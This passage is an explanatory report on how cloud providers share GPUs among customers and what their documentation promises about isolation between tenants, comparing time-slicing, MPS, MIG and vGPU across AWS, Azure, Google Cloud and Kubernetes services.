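# Isolation promises made by fractional, serverless and shared GPU cloud offerings

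## What customers share when they share a GPU

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Most large AI models run on GPUs, and many companies rent them from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. A customer can rent a whole machine or a smaller unit. A fractional GPU is part of one physical chip. A serverless GPU is a chip that the provider attaches to the customer's program on demand, billing only for use. A model endpoint is a running model that the customer pays for by the token or request, without direct access to a GPU. With these smaller units, several customers, or tenants, share the same equipment. A tenant usually does not know who its co-tenants are, and one of them may be hostile. Isolation is whatever keeps tenants apart, and providers use the word for different things.

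### Why weights and prompts are at stake

The valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes where the weights go when a company puts a model into service. The serving software loads them into the GPU's own memory at start-up, and they stay there, normally unencrypted, for as long as the service runs, possibly through millions of requests.

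Prompts are exposed in much the same way. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists prompts, generated text, the model's stored intermediate results and the weights as plaintext in the host machine's memory and on the links between chips. Anyone with enough privilege can read them there, whether they operate the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one host) or the host's operating system, are another tenant, or have physical access. Prompts can also outlast the request, since experiments in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) recovered prompt text from host memory after the GPU had finished its work.

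Confidential computing, a hardware mode of recent server processors and NVIDIA GPUs, protects data in use by encrypting the traffic between host and GPU and shutting out the hypervisor. Jain and colleagues write that most inference (running a trained model) still goes without it because it adds roughly 10–20% to latency. That reason may be weakening, since Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of only 1–3% on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips with a well-configured system. Researchers disagree on whether the mode also encrypts the GPU's memory. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it does not on NVIDIA's H100 but does on the next generation, while Jain and colleagues describe both generations as controlling access to the memory without encrypting it.

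Giving every customer a separate GPU would solve much of the co-tenant problem, but it is expensive. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) puts the price of a Blackwell GPU at $30,000–40,000. The study also monitored 319 GPUs in a university cluster for several months and found that over 70% of jobs used less than a fifth of the GPU's memory, and half kept the compute units less than 5% busy on average. *DeepShare* (2026) cites production studies that found overall utilisation of 25% to 52%. Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, reported 5% utilisation across tens of thousands of clusters, according to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*. Cast AI has an interest in a low number, but none of these figures comes near full use, and an idle GPU costs dollars an hour. Providers therefore have a strong reason to put several customers on one chip.

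### Four kinds of sharing

Tenants can share a chip at the same time, as they do with fractional GPUs. Their data is then in the same memory at once, even if their programs take turns on the compute units. Any isolation between them has to be enforced inside the chip or in its driver, the software that programs use to reach the GPU.

Customers who each have a whole GPU can also share a host machine. A server may hold eight GPUs, and the customers using them can depend on the same processor, main memory and hypervisor. If they run containers (packaged programs that use the host's operating system), they also share the kernel, the core of that operating system. Red Hat, which makes container platforms, points out that upgrading a driver on a shared kernel affects all tenants at once, including any whose software needs the old version.

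When customers use the same GPU in succession, the danger is data left behind by the previous one. *ModelLess* (2026) replayed a week of requests to little-used model services in a simulation that released a service's GPUs after 60 seconds without a request. This freed 47.8% of the week's GPU time for others, and the owner reclaimed each chip about 99 times a day. Half of the free windows lasted about a minute or less. A provider that lent out every window would face nearly two hundred handovers per chip per day and would have to clear the memory at each one.

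Finally, customers can share one running model. A model endpoint typically handles many customers' prompts in one program, using weights that belong to someone else, so for each customer it is mainly their prompts that are at risk. Only the program's own bookkeeping separates one prompt from another, with no hypervisor or chip partition between them.

A single product may combine several of these. For instance, a serverless GPU customer can run on a shared host, on a chip that another customer used a minute earlier.

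### Sharing modes

On any given chip, the provider can choose among several technical modes, most of them named by NVIDIA, that differ in what they separate. With separate memory addresses, a program can refer only to its own data. With separate compute units (which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors), a neighbour's work cannot slow the program down. With separate faults, a neighbour's crash does not affect the program. With separate drivers, a flaw in one tenant's copy does not directly give access to the others.

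Passthrough assigns a whole physical GPU to one virtual machine (VM), and by NVIDIA's definition only the driver inside that VM accesses it. The provider can use a GPU for passthrough or divide it among several VMs, but NVIDIA's *Using GPU Pass-Through* rules out doing both at once. The hypervisor also uses a hardware unit called the IOMMU to limit the GPU to its own VM's memory. VMs still share the host, and may share the fast links between GPUs. Red Hat warns that these links form one shared network by default, so the GPUs of different tenants could communicate unless the operator partitions it.

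Time-slicing lets several programs take turns on the whole GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a guide for the widely used container management system, states that there is "no memory or fault-isolation between replicas", the shares that an administrator hands out. Each process gets an equal share of time, so a tenant who starts ten processes gets ten times as much as a tenant with one, and the guide sets no limit on the number of processes. Tenants also share the compute units, all of the memory and the driver.

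Multi-Process Service (MPS) goes further and lets several programs use the GPU at the same time. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, each program has its own memory addresses, but if one program causes a fatal GPU fault, every program on that chip has to exit before the service accepts new work. The failure can also spread to a second chip. If program B runs on GPUs 0 and 1, a fatal fault by program A on GPU 0 also forces program C to exit, even though C uses only GPU 1. An administrator can cap a program's compute units, but the cap doesn't reserve units for any program. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) see the weak fault isolation as a reason clusters with many tenants hesitate to adopt MPS.

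NVIDIA normally restricts MPS to one user's programs at a time. An optional setting lets several users share it, which NVIDIA describes as "dropping isolation between users". In March 2026, NVIDIA's guide recommended MPS only for cooperating processes that effectively form a single application. NVIDIA had removed that sentence from the passage by October 2026, but Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* still gives much the same advice.

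Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip in hardware into as many as seven instances. According to NVIDIA, each has its own compute units and its own path through the memory system, including cache banks and memory controllers. Faults stay within an instance. The instances still share one physical card, one set of firmware and, according to Red Hat, the GPU driver. MIG also solves only part of the cost problem, because an instance cannot use another instance's idle compute, a drawback NVIDIA (2020) acknowledged when the feature was new.

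A virtual GPU (vGPU) is a device that NVIDIA's management software on the hypervisor presents to a VM as if it were a real chip. In the time-sliced form, the VMs take turns on all the compute units. This form separates VMs considerably better than plain time-slicing does, because each VM runs its own driver and has a fixed portion of the GPU's memory, which stays reserved for it until the operator destroys the vGPU. NVIDIA says this mode provides strong hardware isolation of memory and faults. The VMs still share the compute units and the management software.

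A MIG-backed vGPU runs the VM on a MIG instance with its own compute units, cache and memory bandwidth, in parallel with its neighbours. The VMs still share the management software and the physical card. On two Blackwell server cards, the operator can also time-slice VMs within each MIG instance. On the larger card, NVIDIA allows four instances with three VMs each, or twelve VMs on one GPU. A customer told only that a product uses MIG therefore cannot tell whether they have an instance to themselves.

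| Mode | GPU memory | Compute units | Faults | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | Whole GPU | Whole GPU | Separate | Own |
| Time-slicing | Common stock, no limit per program | In turns | NVIDIA: common; Google Cloud: separate | Common |
| MPS | Own addresses, optional limit | Common, at the same moment | Common | Common |
| MIG | Own portion, own path | Own | Separate | Common |
| Time-sliced vGPU | Own portion | In turns | Separate | Own, above common management software |
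| MIG-backed vGPU | Own portion, own path | Own | Separate | Own, above common management software |

### What "isolation" can mean

The sources in the table disagree about time-slicing partly because they use words differently. In the guide it had online in December 2026, Google Cloud attributes to time-slicing "address space isolation, performance isolation, and error isolation", which is almost the opposite of NVIDIA's description of the same mechanism. Both can probably be right. Each program has its own addresses, as Google Cloud writes, but nothing stops it from filling the memory its neighbours need, as Google Cloud concedes further down. NVIDIA seems to have the second point in mind.

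The quotation shows that "isolation" can mean more than one thing. Performance isolation is a guarantee about speed. NVIDIA mostly explains MIG in these terms, saying that a user can count on steady throughput even if other users overload their own caches. The explanation describes those other users as busy, with no suggestion that they are malicious.

Address space isolation, or memory separation, means that a program cannot read or overwrite another program's data through ordinary use of the chip, whether by accident or on purpose. MPS on current chips provides this but few other protections, so memory separation alone does not guarantee steady speed or protection from crashes.

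A tenant with valuable model weights is likely to read the same word as a security boundary against a hostile customer, which is a stronger claim than either. The boundary has to hold against someone looking for a flaw in the separation itself, for example in a driver that both tenants use. Well-behaved programs never test this, so years of trouble-free operation are weak evidence that the boundary would hold. Google Cloud's sentence doesn't mention attackers, so it shouldn't be read as a promise that the boundary would withstand an attack or as an admission that it would fail.

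NVIDIA's own documentation has had the same problem. An earlier version of its vGPU table described the isolation of time-sliced vGPUs as "strong" but, in the same row, recommended them for deployments without strict isolation requirements. The table now specifies that this caveat applies to compute.

A contractual duty settles who is responsible for a failure, but technical documentation seldom creates one. NVIDIA's 2020 brief lists address space isolation for both forms of vGPU, and its closing legal notice includes the words "No contractual obligations are formed". A cloud customer's contract is with the provider, not NVIDIA, so a provider that merely repeats NVIDIA's description has not necessarily promised anything itself.

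### Three questions for every product

Some providers name the sharing mode they use. When a provider doesn't, the GPU model can sometimes rule out a mode. NVIDIA introduced MIG with its Ampere generation, so a fraction of an older chip such as the Tesla T4 cannot be a MIG instance. In other cases the mode is undisclosed, and a customer should not assume the most favourable one.

The boundary a provider names may be a hypervisor, a hardware partition of the chip, a container, or a sandbox (an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel). The boundary matters separately from the mode, because a customer can have a whole GPU to itself and still have only a container between its program and another customer's on the same host.

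Customers who share a GPU need stronger protection against a neighbour with a faulty program than against a busy one, and stronger protection still against one trying to steal model weights. A promise about busy neighbours therefore does not cover theft. The provider's staff control the hypervisor, and of the protections described here, only confidential computing is meant to keep them out as well.

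## Fractional virtual machines on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud

A fractional virtual machine is a VM, with its own operating system and GPU driver, to which the provider attaches part of a physical GPU. The hypervisor separates the tenants' CPUs and main memory, as it does for any VMs on one host, but the tenants share the GPU. AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud sell these machines mainly for virtual desktops and graphics work. All three also advertise them for running AI models, and the larger slices can hold the weights of a small language model.

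| Product | GPU | Slices | GPU memory per slice | Provider's name for the sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS G6f | NVIDIA L4, 24 GB | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 3, 6, 12 GB | GPU partitioning; vGPU |
| Azure NVads A10 v5 | NVIDIA A10, 24 GB | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 4, 8, 12 GB | GPU partitioning; vGPU |
| Azure NVads V710 v5 | AMD Radeon Pro V710 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 4 GB for a sixth | GPU partitioning |
| Azure NCv6 | NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | 1/4, 1/2 | 24, 48 GB | Fractional GPU |
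| Google Cloud G4 | NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 12, 24, 48 GB | vGPU |

The names in the last column do not show how tenants share the chip, because a vGPU can be time-sliced or MIG-backed and "partitioning" can mean either. None of the three providers' announcements specified which form the products use, but for some products the GPU model is enough to tell.

### AWS: from whole GPUs to an eighth of one

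For years AWS rented out only whole GPUs. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2019, AWS engineer Anthony Liguori spoke about Nitro, the combination of special-purpose cards and a small hypervisor that runs AWS's newer virtual machines. McLellan (2019), in *HOT CHIPS*, reports that when an audience member asked whether AWS did anything to virtualise GPUs, Liguori answered that it supported only dedicated GPUs at that point. He called virtualising them a hard problem, because the links between GPUs are so fast and "no GPUs are designed to be multi-tenant". His answer was not a written policy, but AWS offered no fractional GPUs for almost six more years.

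On 29 July 2025, AWS released G6f, which it described as its "first GPU instances provisioned with GPU partitioning" (an instance is AWS's word for a VM), in *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025). AWS said customers could save money by picking a machine of the right size. On WorkSpaces, AWS's service for renting virtual desktops, the cheapest Windows desktop with a GPU dropped from $537 a month to $193 when fractional GPUs arrived, according to AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces launches Graphics G6, Gr6, and G6f bundles*.

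AWS did not explain why it now considered a GPU fit for sharing. Neither its launch notice nor its product page, *Amazon EC2 G6 Instances* (read in December 2026), mentions isolation or co-tenants. The product page advertises lower costs for customers who cannot fully use an L4.

NVIDIA introduced MIG in 2020, after Liguori's talk, but MIG cannot explain AWS's change of mind with G6f because the L4 lacks it. NVIDIA lists MIG-backed vGPUs for the Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations, and the L4 belongs to another, Ada Lovelace. NVIDIA's *Ada Lovelace Architecture vGPU Types* lists only time-sliced types for the L4, so an eighth of an L4 cannot be a MIG instance.

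That leaves the time-sliced vGPU or some method of AWS's own, and the available details all point to the vGPU. AWS's product page lists the G6f sizes under the heading "Fractional vGPU VMs", and NVIDIA announced the machines with the words "NVIDIA vGPU is now available on AWS". According to AWS's *NVIDIA drivers for your Amazon EC2 instance*, G6f accepts only NVIDIA's GRID driver, which is meant for virtual workstations, while a G6 machine with a whole L4 also accepts NVIDIA's general compute and gaming drivers.

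AWS sells 3 GB slices of the L4, but the smallest L4 slice in NVIDIA's list has 4 GB, with six VMs to a chip. AWS's slice is probably a workstation type, because the list covers the types that NVIDIA licenses for compute work and the GRID driver belongs to the workstation line. The conclusion stays the same, because NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software User Guide* covers the workstation line, and its version for the driver release that AWS sets as the minimum marks the L4 as time-sliced. That release does not support any GPU with MIG.

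The sharing mode of G6f is therefore inferred, though the evidence for it is strong. The L4's 24 GB of memory divides into eight 3 GB slices, so a customer renting one slice may share the chip with up to seven others. AWS does not disclose how it places customers on a GPU or which scheduler divides GPU time among them. NVIDIA's default is its "best-effort" scheduler, but the operator can choose another, and the choice affects how much a busy tenant can slow down the others.

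A less visible hardware change may explain why AWS changed its position, though AWS has not said so. Single-root I/O virtualisation (SR-IOV) is a standard that lets one physical device appear as several, so that each VM gets its own path to the hardware. NVIDIA tells server operators to turn it on for vGPUs on Ampere and newer chips, which include the L4 but none of the GPUs that AWS could have bought in 2019.

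### What AWS promises about processors

AWS has published little about how tenants share an L4, but it has made detailed promises about how they share a CPU. These appear in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, a chapter of its white paper on the security of Nitro. EC2 is AWS's service for renting virtual machines, and a side channel is a way to work out secret data from indirect evidence, such as how long an operation takes. AWS traces the known CPU attacks of this kind to tenants sharing low-level hardware, such as a cache, at the same moment, and to attackers getting themselves rescheduled often on one core and sampling what is left there.

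The chapter does not mention GPUs. This omission mattered little for whole GPUs, because only one customer used the chip at a time. The same questions arise for a divided GPU, and most of the available answers come from NVIDIA's general description of time-sliced vGPUs.

| | Processor, according to AWS | Time-sliced GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Two tenants on the same compute units at once | Never on the same core | No, they take turns (NVIDIA) |
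| Two tenants on the same units in succession | Only on "burstable" machines, a cheaper type | Yes, as the normal way of working (NVIDIA) |
| Clearing of leftover state at each switch | The hypervisor removes all state from the previous tenant | No statement from AWS |
| Memory | No memory pages shared between tenants | Fixed portion for each VM (NVIDIA) |
| Caches | Never the two levels nearest the core, with one old exception; sometimes the last level | No statement from AWS |

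On most AWS machines, a processor core belongs to one customer for as long as the VM runs. The burstable machines are the closest counterpart to a divided GPU, because two customers can use the same core one after the other. AWS says that at every switch, the hypervisor removes what the previous customer left behind. It has published no equivalent promise for the caches and registers of the L4 GPUs that G6f customers use. The L4 may well have the same protection, but customers have no published promise of it to cite.

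AWS also says in the chapter that it designs its systems to avoid whole classes of security issue "which do not have known practical exploitation techniques". By that standard, a lack of known attacks on time-sliced GPUs would not be enough to justify sharing them, and an explanation of the reasoning would be appropriate.

AWS makes its processor promises for all EC2 instances, so a G6f tenant can rely on them for data in main memory and on the processor, but not for data that has moved to the GPU. AWS also lets customers pay to keep other customers off their physical host, an option the chapter describes for EC2 in general.

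AWS's WorkSpaces post states that all the desktops in the G6 family run on Nitro, "which provisions GPUs in pass-through mode", but it also offers desktops with an eighth to a half of a GPU. NVIDIA uses "passthrough" to mean that one VM gets a whole GPU, and in that sense the statement cannot be true of the fractional desktops. AWS most likely carried the sentence over from its G6 product page, which describes the whole-GPU machines in nearly the same words. That page attributes passthrough to G6 and uses "fractionalized GPU profiles" for G6f.

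"Passthrough" could also mean handing one of a GPU's virtual devices to a VM, as engineers sometimes use the term. Microsoft uses it this way for some of its own machines, as described below. Under either reading, the WorkSpaces sentence isn't evidence that a G6f desktop has a GPU to itself.

### Azure's "hardware-backed security boundary"

Microsoft took the opposite approach to AWS. It dates Azure's first divided GPUs to 2019, the year of Liguori's remark. These were the NVv4 machines, which split an AMD Radeon Instinct MI25 among up to eight VMs. When they became generally available, Microsoft wrote that partitioning with SR-IOV "provides a strong, hardware-backed security boundary with predictable performance for each virtual machine". It added that each VM can access only its own GPU resources and that the partitioning "prevents unauthorized access by other VMs".

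That last phrase is the plainest statement about a hostile neighbour that any of the three providers has made for a fractional VM. However, it applies to NVv4, which Microsoft scheduled for retirement on 30 September 2026. Microsoft advised customers to move to NVads A10 v5 or NVads V710 v5.

For NVads A10 v5, Microsoft repeated the sentence about a strong, hardware-backed boundary almost word for word but left out the one about unauthorised access. The nearest equivalents are in two other posts. In the preview announcement, Microsoft wrote that customers can "securely run workloads on virtual GPUs with dedicated GPU frame buffer" (the GPU's memory). Uppal (2022), in *NVads A10 v5 series on Azure*, a post on Microsoft's blog, wrote that each partition "only has access to its own resources".

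Uppal explains that SR-IOV gives the GPU several virtual functions, each of which maps a set of hardware resources to one VM. The VM's driver can then often reach the hardware without going through the host. The term "hardware-backed" fits because the chip helps decide what each VM can reach, but controlling access does not give each VM its own compute units.

The A10 does not support MIG, although its generation, Ampere, introduced the feature. NVIDIA's guide for the workstation line lists the A10 as time-sliced, in a release that supports no GPU with MIG. Uppal gives the smallest slice's type as A10-4Q, meaning 4 GB on an A10. NVIDIA's name for a MIG-backed type would also include the number of MIG slices. Up to six tenants therefore take turns on one A10, and Microsoft's sentence about the boundary refers to this arrangement.

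NVIDIA's descriptions of time-sliced vGPUs vary. In a table comparing the vGPU modes, it labels their isolation "temporal" and that of MIG-backed vGPUs "spatial (hardware)", and it lists multi-tenant use for MIG-backed vGPUs but not for time-sliced ones. On its page about the L4's generation, however, NVIDIA advertises time-sliced vGPUs for multi-tenant sharing. NVIDIA also credits them with hardware-based separation of memory and faults, so it does not strictly contradict Microsoft. But Microsoft calls the boundary as a whole "hardware-backed", while NVIDIA applies "hardware" to particular parts of it. A customer reading only Microsoft's announcement would not learn that tenants take turns on the same compute units.

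The promise of predictable performance is also hard to check from what Microsoft has published. Uppal ran eight graphics programs on slices from a sixth of an A10 up to the full chip. Six sped up at least in proportion to the size of the slice, and the other two ran about five times as fast on the full chip as on a sixth of it. Uppal's post does not report what other tenants were doing on the GPU during the tests, so the results are little evidence of the effect of a busy neighbour and no evidence of the effect of a malicious one.

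Microsoft made its security statements in launch announcements. Its documentation overview of these machines lists sizes, memory and licences but does not mention isolation between slices.

Azure's NVads V710 v5 machines, which went on general sale in April 2025, use an AMD GPU. The launch post, *Introducing NVads V710 v5 series VMs* (Charest, 2025), lists sizes with a sixth, a third, a half or all of the chip, and recommends them for small language models as well as desktops. It refers to "GPU partitioning capabilities" but does not mention a security boundary. NVIDIA's lists of vGPU types do not cover AMD chips. Microsoft used SR-IOV on its earlier AMD machines, so it may do so here, but it has not disclosed whether tenants take turns on the V710's compute units.

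The memory figures for the full V710 also differ, at 28 GB according to Charest and 24 GB according to Microsoft's documentation. Six 4 GB slices come to 24 GB, so the lower figure is probably what Azure allocates. The only isolation detail in the documentation for this series is that each VM gets its own processor threads. Microsoft, like AWS, is more specific about the processor than about the GPU. NVv4 customers who followed Microsoft's advice and chose the V710 left the product with the plainest promise about co-tenants for one whose launch post makes no such promise.

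### Google Cloud's fractional G4

Google Cloud also rents out L4s, but only whole ones. Its fractional VMs use the RTX PRO 6000, a much larger Blackwell chip with 96 GB of memory. Lohmeyer (2026) announced a preview in March 2026 in *Google Cloud and NVIDIA expand AI innovation across industries at GTC 2026*, and said the slices use NVIDIA vGPU technology. Lohmeyer suggests the half for running large language models, the quarter for design work and video, and the eighth for remote desktops. According to Strzelczyk, in *G4 Fractional VMs are now available on Google Cloud!*, the VMs became generally available at the company's Next conference, at first in a single zone in the United States.

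Google Cloud discloses in *About GPU instances*, read in December 2026, that most of its GPU machines use passthrough, whereas with fractional G4 "a single physical GPU can be shared by multiple virtual workstations". Neither this document nor the two announcements contains a statement comparable to Microsoft's. They do not name a security boundary between the slices or mention what one customer could or could not do to another.

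Two statements resemble such a promise but do not make one. The first, in the same document, is a limit of "one concurrent user per GPU or vGPU", which restricts how many people may use a given vGPU and does not concern the other vGPUs on the chip. The second dates from the launch of the G4 series, before Google Cloud sold fractions of it, when Google Cloud wrote that a G4 GPU can be "securely partitioned into up to four fully isolated MIG instances". This describes what a customer can do with a whole GPU, so the programs in those instances all belong to that customer. Google Cloud may well consider MIG good enough to separate different customers, but it has not stated that it uses MIG for its fractional VMs.

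Google Cloud offers confidential computing on the G4 series, but its overview does not specify whether the fractional sizes qualify. A customer who needs it would have to confirm support before choosing a fractional size.

### What the RTX PRO 6000 allows

Google Cloud's G4 and Azure's newest fractional machines both use the RTX PRO 6000. The chip model determines less about how the GPU is divided than it does for the L4, because the RTX PRO 6000 supports MIG (with at most four instances of 24 GB), plain time-slicing, and time-slicing inside a MIG instance. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Architecture vGPU Types* lists the following combinations for the slice sizes that Azure and Google Cloud sell.

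| Slice | Time-sliced on the undivided GPU | Alone on a MIG instance | Time-sliced within a MIG instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, 48 GB | 2 VMs take turns | Yes, instance of two MIG slices | 2 VMs on an instance spanning the whole chip |
| Quarter, 24 GB | 4 VMs take turns | Yes, instance of one MIG slice | 2 VMs on half the chip, or 4 on the whole chip |
| Eighth, 12 GB | 8 VMs take turns | No such type | 2 VMs on a quarter of the chip, or 4 on half of it |

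NVIDIA heads the relevant column "Maximum vGPUs per GPU", but for MIG-backed types on this chip the numbers make sense only per MIG instance. For example, NVIDIA gives a maximum of one for the 24 GB type on a single MIG slice, although four of them fit on the chip. The list covers compute types, whereas Google Cloud ties its fractional machines to NVIDIA's workstation licence. The workstation types appear to follow the same pattern, with names ending in Q instead of C.

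The table shows that a VM with an eighth of a GPU on Google Cloud must share compute units with at least one other VM, because its 12 GB slice is half the size of the smallest MIG instance. Google Cloud could avoid this only by leaving half of the instance's memory unsold, which would defeat the purpose of selling eighths. Depending on the configuration, a tenant with an eighth takes turns with one, three or seven others. The 24 GB and 48 GB slices could each have a MIG instance to themselves or be time-sliced. Google Cloud's descriptions fit both modes, and it does not disclose which one it uses for these sizes.

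In 2026, Microsoft announced fractional sizes of its Azure NCv6 machines, offering graphics customers a quarter or a half of an RTX PRO 6000. As late as April, it had documented only whole-GPU sizes, in preview. The announcement does not mention isolation. However, Microsoft's *GPU Configuration*, part of a reference design for running robot simulations on Azure, describes a whole-GPU machine of the same series. Azure's host turns MIG on, and the customer sees the GPU as type DC-4-96Q, which in NVIDIA's naming scheme is a MIG-backed vGPU that uses all four slices and all 96 GB.

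MIG has no obvious benefit for a whole-GPU customer, so Azure has probably turned it on across the series, and the half and quarter sizes are then probably MIG-backed too. That would give stronger isolation than on the A10. A tenant might still share its instance, because the host can place two or four 24 GB VMs on a larger one. The customer could tell these cases apart by the type name, if it is readable from inside the VM.

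According to Microsoft's reference design, a customer who tries to turn MIG off or create new instances from inside the VM gets an error for insufficient permissions, so a tenant cannot redraw the partitions. Microsoft calls the arrangement "SR-IOV vGPU passthrough", but it is not passthrough in NVIDIA's sense. With the H100, according to the same document, Azure hands the physical device to the VM. With the RTX PRO 6000, even a customer who pays for the entire GPU reaches it through the vGPU software on the host. That customer has no co-tenant on the chip but still depends on the host software.

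The same ambiguity could arise with AWS's newer hardware. *Amazon EC2 G7 instances are now generally available* (2026) announced machines with up to eight RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell GPUs in June 2026. NVIDIA says this chip supports up to two MIG slices and lists both time-sliced and MIG-backed types for it. The model number is enough to identify the mode for a fraction of an L4, but it would not be enough for a fraction of an RTX PRO 4500.

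Some smaller sellers describe the partition more explicitly, though not always more reliably. Menkisys' *NVIDIA Blackwell 6000 Pro vGPU Server* (2026), an offer from a small hosting company, lists profiles such as 1g.12gb, 2g.24gb and 4g.48gb for its RTX PRO 6000 machines, where the first number is the count of MIG slices and the second is the memory. These names do not guarantee each customer a separate MIG instance, because all three profiles have half the memory of the instance they run on, and NVIDIA's list allows two VMs on the instance in each case. A customer with 2g.24gb may therefore share compute units with one other tenant, while a customer with 2g.48gb would not. Menkisys also advertises an 8g.96gb profile, which cannot exist on a chip with four MIG slices, so customers should ask the company to confirm the actual configuration before relying on the names.

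## Kubernetes services where the customer chooses the sharing mode

Kubernetes manages containers across a cluster of machines, called nodes. The three big clouds each sell it as a service: Amazon EKS, Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) and Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS). The customer rents the nodes, and Kubernetes places work on them in Pods, small groups of containers that run together. A node is normally a VM, often with whole GPUs, that belongs to a single cloud customer, and the provider's hypervisor separates it from other customers' VMs.

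Inside that VM, Kubernetes gives each container a whole GPU unless the customer turns on time-slicing, MPS or MIG, which let several Pods share one. If those Pods belong to different teams or to the customer's own paying users, the customer becomes their provider, and any promise of isolation comes from the customer. The cloud company describes each mode, and the customer has to judge from that description whether the mode is good enough.

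Fractional nodes are an exception. On these nodes, other cloud customers may be assigned the rest of the GPU, whatever the customer does inside its own VM. *Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA) with NVIDIA virtualized GPU (vGPU) on AKS* (Desai and Deshmukh, 2026) describes vGPUs as common for smaller workloads. Google Cloud's *Share GPUs across workloads with GPU time-sharing* rules out time-slicing, MPS and MIG on G4 machines with less than one GPU.

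The isolation a customer should provide depends on who its users are. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* distinguishes three cases. Employees and contractors are "semi-trusted", and ordinary container isolation may be enough for them. A customer that offers Kubernetes itself as a service should assume that its users run untrusted code, and should add a sandbox. In the third case, users reach only an application and don't interact with Kubernetes directly. AWS adds that only the cluster provides a strong security boundary, because an attacker who takes over one node can read its secrets and may be able to move to other nodes. This guidance does not mention GPUs.

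NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, written for companies that operate GPU clouds, is stricter about nodes. It requires each worker node to belong to exactly one tenant, meaning one customer of the cloud, because containers within a VM may be less well separated than VMs are. It doesn't require separate nodes for users within the same customer, but asks operators and tenants to take the weaker separation into account.

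### Time-slicing on EKS and GKE

AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* states that time-slicing "does not offer memory or compute isolation between Pods that share a GPU". Google Cloud, which calls the mode time-sharing, writes that GKE enforces address space, performance and error isolation between the containers on a GPU. Both companies are describing the same NVIDIA mechanism, and their statements are easier to reconcile by taking each resource separately.

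AWS and Google Cloud describe memory differently, just as NVIDIA and Google Cloud do. Each program has its own memory addresses but no limit on how much memory it can fill. AWS discusses only the missing limit and advises putting fewer Pods on each GPU, while Google Cloud tells customers to set limits within their own programs.

AWS calls its compute sharing "best-effort" and does not guarantee any Pod a proportional share. Google Cloud says every process gets a fair turn because the chip can interrupt a program in mid-computation. Each program still waits longer as others join, and GKE allows up to 48 containers on one GPU, so a fair turn does not guarantee speed. Google Cloud tells customers to expect some loss of performance.

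The statements about errors are harder to reconcile. The documentation for Bottlerocket, AWS's operating system for container nodes, follows NVIDIA in ruling out fault isolation, while Google Cloud claims error isolation. AWS and Google may be referring to different failures. An ordinary crash could end one program without affecting the others on the chip, while a fault that forces a chip reset would stop them all. This is a guess, because neither company defines its term.

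Neither description makes clear what a hostile program could do. AWS's sentence could be read to mean that a neighbour can read model weights straight out of GPU memory or, given the explanation that follows it, that the worst outcome is an out-of-memory error. Google Cloud's list of isolations sounds much safer, but Google Cloud also gives the clearer warning. "To avoid security issues", it says, customers should only time-share a GPU among workloads "in the same trust boundary". Its overview of multi-tenancy says that Pods sharing a GPU through time-slicing or MPS "are vulnerable to each other, and must trust each other". A customer who compared only the first sentences would therefore rank the two services the wrong way round.

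The overview also covers Pods that use a GPU one after the other. According to Google Cloud, GPUs do not automatically clear their memory or control registers between Pods, whereas Linux zeros ordinary memory before giving it to a new process. The customer has to reboot or delete the VM between mutually untrusted workloads. This also applies to customers who never turned on sharing, because a whole GPU can pass from one user's Pod to another's. AWS and Microsoft give no such instruction in their guides to GPU sharing.

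A customer acting as provider also has trouble identifying a misbehaving user. NVIDIA advises operators to monitor nodes for abuse and attack patterns, but AWS notes that NVIDIA's monitoring tool cannot attribute GPU use to individual containers under time-slicing on EKS. Google Cloud reports usage for time-slicing and MPS only for the whole node.

### MPS and its limits

Unlike time-slicing, MPS caps each container's memory and compute threads. According to Google Cloud's *Share GPUs with multiple workloads using NVIDIA MPS*, GKE divides both equally by default, so three containers on an L4 get about 8 GB and a third of the threads each. The caps do not cover memory bandwidth or the video encoders, so one container can still slow down the others by using those heavily. GKE passes the caps to the container as environment variables, which the workload's author can change. Google Cloud's example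 lowers the share of threads to 20%, but the company does not specify whether a user could raise it.

The bigger concern with untrusted users is that MPS requires every Pod using it to join the host's inter-process communication, the channels through which programs on one machine exchange messages and data. Google Cloud warns that this gives the container access to host resources and "introduces security risks". Turning on MPS therefore weakens the separation between container and host, in addition to any effect on isolation within the GPU.

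AWS's *Dynamic Resource Allocation for GPUs on Amazon EKS* recommends MPS for small concurrent workloads "with memory isolation", but Microsoft, writing about AKS, says that MPS processes share GPU memory and that the mode does not provide strong isolation. AWS probably uses "memory isolation" to mean that the customer can cap each program's memory, including when it says that time-slicing lacks it. Someone who took the phrase as a security rating would prefer MPS to time-slicing for hostile users, whereas Google Cloud puts the two in the same category.

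### One partition, four assessments

The providers differ most on MIG. AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* states that a workload on one instance "cannot affect a workload on another" and suggests MIG for multi-tenant inference. AWS's *Manage NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* also suggests it for environments with "compliance requirements for hardware-isolated tenancy". Google Cloud's *Running multi-instance GPUs* also says MIG provides hardware isolation, but its first listed limitation is that using MIG partitions with GKE is "not recommended for untrusted workloads".

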